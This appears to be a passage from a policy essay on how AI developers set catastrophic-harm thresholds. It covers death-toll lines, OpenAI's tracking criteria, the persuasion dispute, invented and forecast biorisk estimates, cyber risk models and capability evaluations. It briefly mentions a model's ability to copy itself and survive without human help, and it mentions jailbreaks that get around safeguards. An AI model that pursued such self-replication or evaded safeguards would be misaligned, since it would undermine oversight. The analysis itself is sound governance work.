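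The absence of a large attack in the record does not rule one out either. If the chance of one had been 6% every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 50 years. The whole record also predates AI models that novices could ask for help. The record does show that an attack with 100 deaths would far exceed what non-state groups have managed with these weapons so far. If a model made such an attack likely, its developer could not describe the attack as similar to past ones.

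### Reasons for a high line

OpenAI's one-sentence explanation for its high bar is that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. That is a reason to keep a separate list of severe risks, but it doesn't establish how severe a risk must be to qualify. Arguments for where to set the line have to come from how developers use their thresholds and from older debates about dangerous technologies.

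Perhaps the most natural reason to set the line at mass casualties is that nobody can undo the harm. But every death is irreversible, so this reason alone would justify setting the line at a single death. Scale matters because societies usually learn to control a product by letting people use it, watching for accidents and correcting the design. This only works if the first accident is survivable and there is time before the second. A chemical attack that kills 150 people may be over in hours, and the developer could then restrict the model before anyone tried again. An epidemic would keep spreading whatever the developer did to the model. Irreversibility therefore supports Anthropic's comparison with a pandemic better than METR's figure of 100 deaths, except where the model's weights are already public or stolen, because nobody can recall such a model after even a small first attack.

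The victims of an attack also never agreed to the risk. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad investment advice at least chose to use the chatbot, but passengers attacked on an underground train made no such choice. Safety regulation often reflects this difference. British regulators, for example, tolerate a higher risk of death for workers in a hazardous industry than for the public nearby. Lack of consent gives a developer reason to be stricter about bystanders than about users, but this applies at any number of deaths, including when a driverless car hits a single pedestrian. Large numbers change the remedy, because a company cannot ask thousands of strangers for permission or settle with each of them privately. If anyone can accept the risk for them, it is presumably a government, but the companies have mostly set these lines themselves.

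Liability is a more promising way to derive a specific number. The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that mark, a $1 billion disaster would cost about two years' revenue and might bankrupt it, so further deaths would add little to its incentive to be careful. The largest technology companies could easily pay $1 billion, though not hundreds of billions. The argument therefore supports a line that rises with the developer's wealth, but none of the published lines does.

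Lawsuits may also fail for reasons other than size. When an attacker uses a model, the attacker is the obvious culprit. The original text of New York's RAISE Act would have attributed such harm to the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor, the attack was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. Those obstacles are the same for five deaths as for 5,000. Insurance doesn't solve this problem either, since ordinary policies often exclude war and nuclear accidents. For civil nuclear power, the United States responded in 1957 with a law that pooled insurance and capped operators' liability, alongside government licensing. Uninsurable harm has thus been an argument for having someone other than the operator decide what is safe enough.

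Developers also rely on ordinary rules to handle smaller harms. Anthropic says it wants to keep its scaling policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and points to its usage policy and its research on social effects for other concerns. This seems reasonable for fraud or defamation, which police, courts and regulators have long experience handling. It is less convincing for an attack that would kill 30 people, because consumer-protection offices are not equipped to prevent one and the company would need much the same filters and monitoring as for a larger attack.

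Finally, a few clear cases are easier to act on. Tests for dangerous capabilities are expensive, and a promise to hold back a model is more credible if employees, rivals and governments all agree that the outcome would be terrible. OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework in 2025 because it had not used them in running the process. This argument has limits. Although everybody can recognise a mass-casualty attack afterwards, a developer has to judge beforehand whether its model makes one more likely, and a high death toll doesn't make that judgement any clearer.

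### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for deciding which dangers belong in a framework. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of its criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework.

The risk must be plausible, meaning OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. It must be measurable, so that tests can closely track the potential for that harm. It must be severe, with at least one plausible scenario that reaches the company's figures in the table above. It must be "net new", meaning the outcome could not be achieved at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. And it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to stop it once it begins.

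Only one of the five criteria is about the size of the harm. The requirement that a risk be measurable depends on the state of testing, so it can exclude a danger that is large but hard to study. OpenAI keeps a second list, called "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but fail one or more criteria for now. One of these is a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The company promises to study the capabilities on this list, and its listed response for self-replication is to move it to the tracked list.

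The word "or" makes the last criterion looser than it first appears. A chemical attack qualifies because its effects are immediate, and an engineered epidemic could qualify because nobody could stop it in time. A harm that builds up slowly and can still be corrected does not qualify. This exclusion follows the same reasoning as the argument from irreversibility, and it does more than the casualty figure to keep gradual social harms off the list.

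### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI's original framework treated persuasion as a tracked category. OpenAI dropped it in the 2025 version, explaining that these risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what it would do instead: set rules for how its models behave, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for this danger before release and would watch for violations afterwards.

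Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that makes tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said it ignored context, because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might start to drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them.

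A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. This is the best argument for the removal, and it rests on the measurability criterion. It isn't conclusive, because testers can measure persuasion itself: researchers at Cornell and MIT have measured how well chatbots get people to question conspiracy theories. But testers have no way to link a change in someone's opinion to thousands of casualties.

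The other criteria give mixed results. Propaganda has contributed to mass killing before, so a path to severe harm is plausible. Governments and parties could already run influence campaigns in 2021, but not as cheaply as with a chatbot, so the risk may still count as "net new" because OpenAI's definition includes cost. The harm is seldom instantaneous. Whether it is irremediable depends on the case, since voters can reverse an election result at the next election unless the winner abolishes elections. A company could apply the criteria in good faith and reach either answer, so they settle the matter less clearly than OpenAI's explanation implies.

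Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, and tied it to expected harm "at severe scale", the phrase it also uses for weapons. The EU Code makes harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) included it in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. OpenAI therefore now covers manipulation where the law requires it, but still leaves it out of the framework that the company calls its foundation. SB 53 doesn't require it, and a model that persuaded people to riot would not fit any of the routes to harm in that law's definition.

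### Radiological and nuclear weapons

METR's template leaves out radiological weapons because they would kill too few people and nuclear weapons because the material is too hard to get. METR supports the first exclusion only with a reference to an encyclopedia article on "dirty bombs", which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Accidents also suggest that few people would die. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy device. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. The authorities examined more than 100,000 people and had to demolish houses. The low death toll fits METR's expectation, but the other harm shows how much the exclusion depends on counting only deaths. A dirty bomb in the centre of a large city might pass California's $1 billion line without killing anyone, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both name radiological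 weapons.

The case against including nuclear weapons depends on who is using the model. A novice, the actor in METR's tier, has no realistic way to obtain nuclear material. A government may already have it, in which case expertise could be scarcer than material. OpenAI's research category for nuclear and radiological threats allows for this possibility, because it includes help that would significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat while remaining undetected.

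OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks off its tracked list in 2025. Like METR, it mentioned the physical barriers, but it added that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. It also judged that nuclear risks are likely to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, and said it would prioritize nuclear risks in its research. The potentially deadliest weapon is therefore missing from the main list partly because a private company cannot fully test for it. That may be a sensible way to divide the work between companies and governments, but a missing tier does not mean that the harm would be small.

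### Objections to a high line

Critics of a high threshold often begin with the smaller harms it misses. If a model contributed to one death a day through bad medical advice, it would be involved in 365 deaths in a year, more than three times METR's figure, yet no single incident would come near the 50 casualties in SB 53. Developers can reply that such deaths leave evidence, which gives doctors, journalists and regulators a chance to notice and force a correction, whereas a large attack gives no such chance. That reply is sound only if someone is counting the deaths and the company responds when the count rises, and a safety framework restricted to catastrophes can't provide evidence of either.

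The number looks arbitrary, and its history in California and New York does little to change that. New York apparently took its figure from another state along with the text it borrowed. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. There is no deep reason to set a speed limit at 50 instead of 48, but drivers still need one number. For most weapons, the choice between 50 and 100 deaths also matters little, because a model that can help someone make the smaller weapon can usually help with the larger. The choice matters more in borderline cases. Whether radiological weapons are covered depends on the unit of harm, and a developer that used OpenAI's "thousands" in place of METR's 100 could argue that many chemical attacks fall below its threshold. It would be fairer to criticise a developer for failing to explain these exclusions than for picking a round number.

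A body count also leaves out damage to society. The anthrax letters killed five people, but they also disrupted the postal service and closed offices in Congress. Most of the documents add a threshold for financial damage, which covers a ruined power grid but not a rigged election or the loss of a free press. New York's law excludes a fall in the value of shares, so a cyberattack that caused a market crash would count only for the property it damaged. METR's template, in line with the EU's broader definition of systemic risk, lists threats to freedom of expression and concentrations of power for developers to consider, but gives no figure for them. No one seems to have found a convincing unit for measuring such harms, and a developer that waits for one will meanwhile track the harms that are easiest to count.

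The hardest objection to answer is that a single threshold covers harms of very different sizes. A weapon that kills 100 people and one that kills 7 million differ by a factor of 70,000, and METR's "more than 100" covers both. If the two were equally likely, almost all the expected deaths would come from the larger one, so a developer who focused on keeping amateurs from a small attack could be addressing a tiny part of the risk. METR's single floor is defensible as a trigger for safeguards, because identity checks and filters help against both weapons and a developer may not know in advance which one a user has in mind, but it is a poor guide to how strong those safeguards should be. A filter that stops 99 attempts in 100 might be adequate for the first weapon and far too weak for the second. The additional expert tier that METR suggests doesn't set a higher death toll, so a developer with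 both tiers would still have to work out how much more protection the larger harm requires.

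## From a limit on deaths to a capability threshold

A death toll describes how bad an outcome would be, but a developer also has to decide what probability of that outcome is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues propose a way to combine the two into a capability threshold. Their method requires a limit on risk, a model of how an AI system's abilities could lead to deaths, and an estimate for each step in that model.

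### How the method works

Someone, ideally a regulator, first sets a risk threshold. The limit might be that a model may add no more than one expected death a year from biological attacks, averaged over many hypothetical years. The developer then builds a risk model, which describes the steps by which a capability could lead to the harm: a person decides to attack, gets the materials, makes a weapon and releases it, and people die. Describing every possible route to harm is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Finally, the developer works out how capable a model could become before the estimated risk passes the limit, and sets the capability threshold at that level. The developer can also use the risk model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back down.

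The developer does most of the work once, when turning a limit on deaths into a capability threshold. After that, testers only have to find out what each new model can do, which is much easier than estimating deaths. Similarly, US nuclear regulators use safety goals to judge which general requirements all plants should meet. Most industries use risk thresholds more directly. They estimate the risk of a particular activity and add safety measures until the estimate is below the limit.

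Whoever sets the limit must also decide which deaths count, and over what period. A narrower scope calls for a stricter limit. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. For AI, a period of one year would suit company planning, but it could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit would probably have to cover the whole world, since an attacker can use a model anywhere. It would also need to define which causes count, for example by including deaths from an attack but not deaths that follow from workers losing jobs to AI.

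Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes, measured as a difference instead of a ratio. (Whether the starting point should include competitors' models is a separate dispute, about marginal risk.)

### What other industries accept

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours applies to each type of failure separately. When regulators set it, airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of them. That suggested a target of one in 10 million flight-hours for all system failures together. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the total. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at exactly this limit would average one catastrophic failure of a given type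 every 20 years.

British nuclear regulation leaves a wide band between its unacceptable level of risk (1 in 10,000 a year) and its broadly acceptable one (1 in a million). Within that band, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a rule that goes back to a 1974 law. The operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. Suppose a measure costs $20 million a year and would prevent one expected death, which a government values at $13 million. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the measure, but ALARP would probably require it, because $20 million is not grossly more than $13 million.

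ALARP would fill a gap in the AI frameworks, even though critics have called it vague and blamed it for excessive caution and for holding back innovation. A developer whose model is just below a capability threshold has no duty under that threshold to make the model safer, but ALARP would require the developer to add any cheap safeguard that reduced the risk.

Many regulators also set separate limits for accidents that kill several people at once, and these usually tighten as the death toll rises. Engineers draw them on an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths (N) on one axis and the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least that many on the other. Under a Dutch guideline for hazardous sites, accidents that kill 10 or more people should happen at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more at most once in 10 million years. The allowed frequency falls by a factor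 of 100 when the number of deaths rises by a factor of 10, whereas a rule that only held expected deaths constant would reduce it by a factor of 10. Under the stricter rule, one disaster with 100 deaths counts as worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each, perhaps because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in an industry.

An AI regulator could not simply copy a number from these industries, because their limits for large accidents vary widely. Many use the same limit for the risk to a single person, 1 in a million a year. But for an accident with 1,000 deaths, Koessler and colleagues report acceptable frequencies from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat such an accident as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, which is 100,000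 times stricter.

Most regulators appear to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving. Few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Maritime regulators came closest by calculating how much benefit aviation produces for each death and applying the same ratio to shipping. They measured benefit by company revenue, which would work badly for AI because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company whose model helped make it.

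### A worked example

The arithmetic behind a capability threshold is short. All the numbers in this example are invented.

*Added deaths per year = attempts per year × rise in the probability of success × mean deaths per success*

Suppose five people or groups try to carry out a biological attack each year, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. If a model raises each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2%, it adds 5 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 50 expected deaths a year. If safeguards remove 90% of that uplift, the chance of success rises only to 1.1%, and the model adds 5 expected deaths a year.

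The developer sets a threshold by working backwards from the limit on deaths. If the limit is one added death a year, the chance of success can rise by at most 1 ÷ (5 × 1,000), or 0.02 percentage points. Without safeguards, a model may therefore raise that chance from 1% to at most 1.02%.

No experiment could check that directly, because reliably detecting so small a difference would require a trial with about 4 million people in each group. A developer that wanted to keep to this limit would have to use an easier measure, such as the score on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and estimate what score corresponds to a rise of 0.02 points, which would add its own error.

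The calculation so far assumes that every successful attack kills 1,000 people. Suppose instead that 1 success in 100 starts an epidemic that kills a million, while the other 99 still kill 1,000 each. The mean death toll per successful attack increases from 1,000 to 10,990, and the unprotected model adds about 550 deaths a year instead of 50. The rare epidemic accounts for 500 of those deaths. With the same safeguards, the model still adds 55 deaths a year, and the largest acceptable rise shrinks to less than 0.002 percentage points.

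The threshold now depends mainly on the figure with the least evidence. If 1 successful attack in 1,000 led to the epidemic instead of 1 in 100, the total would fall from 550 deaths to about 100. A company could not learn from experience which figure was right. The unprotected model causes one extra successful attack every 20 years on average, and one extra epidemic every 2,000 years, so the company could sell it for decades without seeing anything go wrong.

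Suppose instead that a developer skips this calculation and decides that a rise of one percentage point or more is "significant" and requires safeguards. Under the first set of assumptions, a model just below the threshold gets no special safeguards and adds almost 50 deaths a year, while a slightly more capable model gets them and adds 5. The developer has implicitly accepted almost 50 deaths a year. Any capability threshold implies a tolerance in this way. Outsiders cannot work out the tolerance behind the published tiers, because words like "significantly" don't specify the rise in probability and the frameworks include no estimate of the number of attempts.

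### Estimates of biological risk

Researchers have begun to replace the invented numbers with estimates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, modelled attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share of them could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how many attacks would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti drew the estimates from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

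Righetti then asked how the result would change if AI systems passed a specific capability threshold. The threshold requires a randomised trial to show that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and a panel of experts to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

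The range around the last figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Six subject experts and five "superforecasters" (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median was lower, at 8,000 deaths a year, and their range was even wider.

The formula above holds the number of attempts constant. Righetti assumes that a more capable model would also lead more people to try, and doubles the share of science graduates who would. A trial that measures only whether people succeed at a task would miss the risk from these additional attempts.

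Righetti concludes that a model past this threshold would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, since 12,000 additional deaths a year are equivalent to about $100 billion. But OpenAI's definition describes the size of an outcome, not its probability, so an epidemic that killed 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate, would count as severe harm however unlikely it was. OpenAI would need to add an acceptable probability before anyone could properly compare its definition with the threshold.

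A larger group of experts has given similar answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The institute asked them for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. That increase of 1.2 percentage points, multiplied by at least 100,000 deaths, comes to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. Righetti also co-wrote this survey, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

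Most of the experts thought AI would not reach that test score until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025, when the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test. By the experts' estimates, the higher risk had arrived about five years earlier than most of them expected.

The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about 90% of the increase in risk from AI. But a developer cannot pass a DNA-screening law, so it should not count the whole reduction when deciding whether its own safeguards are good enough.

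### How far to trust the forecasters

One laboratory trial has provided a check on estimates like these. The non-profit Active Site tested whether AI models available in summer 2025 helped novices with laboratory work, and the institute asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group and 5.2% of the AI group completed them, a difference that chance could explain. Virologists made the least accurate predictions, although they knew the most about the work.

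The forecasters had therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people with lab work. Because these errors are in opposite directions, a developer could not correct both by raising or lowering every estimate.

The trial only slightly changed the forecasters' views of the overall danger. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also disagreed widely, which the median does not show. Before the trial, a quarter of them had put the chance at 0.005% or less and another quarter had put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

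Even so, Parry and colleagues collected forecasts that directly link a test result to a level of risk, which Koessler's method needs and few others have tried to produce. They asked what the outbreak risk would be if a future trial found that AI helped novices more. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A regulator willing to accept a 0.5% risk could interpolate between the first two forecasts and set the capability threshold at a success rate of about 15%. The calculation would be crude and the forecasts are contested, but everyone could see how the threshold was chosen.

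### Models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are more common than biological attacks, so there is more data to start from. The research organisation SaferAI set out a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) and applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The researchers choose representative scenarios, such as a certain kind of criminal group attacking a certain kind of company. They break each scenario into steps and use threat reports and past cases to estimate the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. They then choose test results that could indicate how much AI helps, estimate its effect on each step, and combine the estimates into a total.

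The link between test results and attacks comes mostly from expert judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The researchers also had language models act as experts, and a human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts considered how scores on two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, would affect the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. A computer then draws a value from each estimate's range thousands of times to produce a range for the yearly damage.

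The totals are in money, but the method would work for deaths. It also shows where in an attack AI matters most. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who has to work through a large codebase, a step that may rarely succeed without AI. If that step is the bottleneck, testing a model on it is more informative than testing the model's general hacking ability, and a safeguard that blocks it would do more good than one that blocks an easy step.

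Jackson and colleagues criticise most current risk models for treating the steps of an attack as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker using an AI model has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If the same skill decides all five, so that an attacker who completes one completes them all, it succeeds 50% of the time. The true probability lies somewhere between, and AI probably pushes it towards the higher figure because one model can help with every step. Researchers could estimate how the quantities in a risk model depend on each other, but a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs to consider.

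The comparison with a world without AI will also become harder. As attackers come to use AI routinely, fewer recent attacks will show what people can do without it. Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to estimate uplift only through experiments with volunteers.

### Setting thresholds without reliable estimates

A developer could decide that these estimates are too weak to use and set cautious thresholds directly. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, take roughly this position in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They want developers to estimate both likelihood and severity, using graded scales such as 0 to 10 deaths, 11 to 100 deaths and so on, but they argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety until the estimates improve.

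Raman and colleagues propose a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that is based on capability and does not specify a number of deaths. A model crosses it when it is "substantially more useful" than sources such as the scientific literature and technical manuals for planning or carrying out an attack. They acknowledge that this could be too strict. A model that gave novices the knowledge might be tolerable if they had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They set the threshold conservatively because nobody can estimate that chance reliably.

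They recommend several ways to build in a margin of safety. A developer should act when the increase in risk is substantial, without waiting for it to become severe. If it plans to release a model's weights publicly, it could set the threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, since it cannot take the model back. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can often get around them. In the worked example, that would mean using the figure of 50 deaths instead of the 5 that remain if the safeguards work as planned.

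Developers can also allow for uncertainty in their tests. Suppose the limit is a rise of one percentage point in the chance of success, and a trial finds a rise of 0.5 points, with a plausible range from zero to 2. The average is below the limit, but the top of the range is above it. Raman and colleagues say a developer could compare either figure with the limit, and advise a developer in this position to run a larger study. Using the top of the range gives the developer a reason to do so, because a small, imprecise trial would no longer be enough to clear a model.

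These margins are sensible, but someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The researchers define "substantial" only as more than detectable, and their example of a complete threshold uses "x%" and "y%" in place of numbers. "Halfway to human expert" also implies some number of expected deaths, which could be far too high or far too low.

### What the published frameworks state

SaferAI has examined how far companies go in stating a tolerance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

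Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Most described outcomes they wanted to avoid, and xAI's framework at the time gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also had a figure for severe harm, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of that harm the company would accept. Almost none of the companies described seeking outside guidance on how much risk to take.

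None of the companies also set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Without one, nobody can tell whether the safeguards remove 90% of the uplift or 50%. In the worked example, removing 90% leaves 5 deaths a year, and removing 50% leaves 25.

The scores need some care. Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies promised in their frameworks, so a company with good internal estimates and a vague public document would score badly. SaferAI also develops quantitative risk models and helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies assessed. Several companies have revised their frameworks since. But the finding about probability is easy to check and still applies to the five current chemical and biological tiers compared earlier, none of which states an acceptable probability.

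A company that did state a tolerance for each risk would also have to consider the total. If it allowed one expected death a year from each of four dangers, it would be accepting four a year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers mostly judge risks one at a time and leave the total implicit. The EU Code requires signatories to judge both the individual risks and the total. Adding up deaths is easier than combining them with financial losses or violations of rights. It is also unclear whether a low risk in one area could make up for a high risk in another. Some transport rules allow such trades, but a low risk from hacking would not help the victims of an epidemic.

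### Whether the numbers help

Koessler and colleagues regard the difficulty of estimating AI risk as the main argument against risk thresholds. Aviation regulators can count accidents over millions of flights, but there is no comparable record of epidemics caused by people using AI, and some dangers, such as loss of control over a model, have no precedent at all. Developers know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them, so neither has all the information needed for an estimate.

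Unlike faulty machine parts, attackers also adapt. A terrorist who finds one route blocked may try a different weapon, another company's model or no model at all. Safeguards that would have stopped 90% of past attempts may therefore prevent far fewer than 90% of future deaths. Experts have long disagreed about whether to apply this kind of calculation to terrorism, and Righetti cites two researchers who used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions.

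Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. For example, "14,000 deaths a year" sounds like a measurement, but the estimate ranges from 1,200 to 305,000. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to choose assumptions that keep the estimate below its limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage of an attack to different assessors, some of them from outside the company, so that no one can easily adjust the total.

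Putting a number on acceptable deaths also raises a moral objection. Someone has to decide how much a life is worth, how to weigh deaths against medical advances, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor, and reasonable people will disagree about all three.

The best reply is that developers make these judgements anyway. A company that releases a model has accepted some chance of deaths, and leaving out the number makes that choice harder to see and criticise. Setting an explicit limit before the tests also makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk they revealed was acceptable. Different dangers can also be measured in the same unit, which can show that a company is spending heavily on a small risk while neglecting a larger one. These are convincing reasons to publish estimates along with their ranges and assumptions. But they don't make the estimates accurate, and a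 calculation of 0.9 deaths instead of 1.1 would be a poor reason to release a model.

That is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more thorough tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to stop the release. The company would also use the estimates to check whether its capability thresholds were set at the right level. It could keep a capability threshold that looked too lax given the estimates if the capability had large benefits or there were good reasons to think the estimates were wrong.

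This last exception could make the rule ineffective, since a company can nearly always find a reason to doubt an inconvenient estimate. It would be safer if someone else judged whether the reason was good enough. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to define the risk thresholds themselves, as regulators do in aviation. In a survey that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds for intolerable risk.

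## Deciding whether a model has reached a tier

A developer that has set a capability threshold must find out whether its model is above it. Developers test the model on safer or easier tasks and infer how much it would help with making a weapon. The most direct test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that.

To decide whether a model has reached a tier, the developer chooses substitute tasks, tries to draw out the model's full ability, compares the results with a cut-off, allows a margin for error, and then asks experts to judge the evidence as a whole.

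### From test results to a judgement

Developers choose test tasks by working out where a model could help cause harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines its critical levels by the minimal set of capabilities those paths require. In May 2025, Anthropic described a fairly typical set of tests in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It asked the models questions about virology and laboratory protocols, set them long design tasks to complete with software tools, had biodefence specialists question them, and ran a trial in which people used them to plan an attack. Anthropic ran no tests of its own on chemical weapons and relied on a US government agency for nuclear and radiological ones, so its finding on CBRN weapons was mostly about biology.

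To measure a model's full ability, testers prefer a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. They add search and specialist software, rewrite their prompts after failures, and allow several attempts. Even then, OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound, because better prompts or tools might produce better results. Its system card for ChatGPT Agent, a 2025 system that could browse the web and run software by itself, reports that while SecureBio was testing the system, it began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and its scores on some questions fell below those of an older model. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, since a model with web access may find the answers online.

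Many cut-offs are based on human scores, and which score is used can decide whether a model reaches the cut-off. On OpenAI's questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. A developer could therefore truthfully report either that its model outscored most experts or that it scored below their consensus.

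Other cut-offs are fixed numbers with a gap between them as a safety margin. On Anthropic's long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted as evidence that the model was below the tier, and a score above 80% as evidence that it had reached it. A score in between called for more tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* builds in a margin differently, by setting an "alert threshold" meant to trigger before a model reaches the critical level. METR's template would make the margin depend on how uncertain the results are, but it gives no formula.

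The last step has no numerical cut-off. Anthropic asked the specialists who had questioned its models to write a report on whether releasing the models without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. OpenAI gave seven experts three to five hours each with ChatGPT Agent and asked how much it would help people with different levels of training. Experts can notice when a model gets the easy parts right but fails at the step that matters, which an average score doesn't show, but their judgments are harder to reproduce than a score.

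### Why no score translates into deaths

A person who gets a correct answer from a model must still understand it, obtain materials, do the laboratory work, avoid the police and carry out an attack. A risk model can connect these steps, but each connection is an estimate. Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4 system card that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

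Low scores are more informative than high ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause severe harm. A model that cannot answer them is probably not dangerous in this way, but one that can may or may not be, so the test adds little once models pass it. For example, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below the tier even though it had already beaten the average expert on SecureBio's virology questions.

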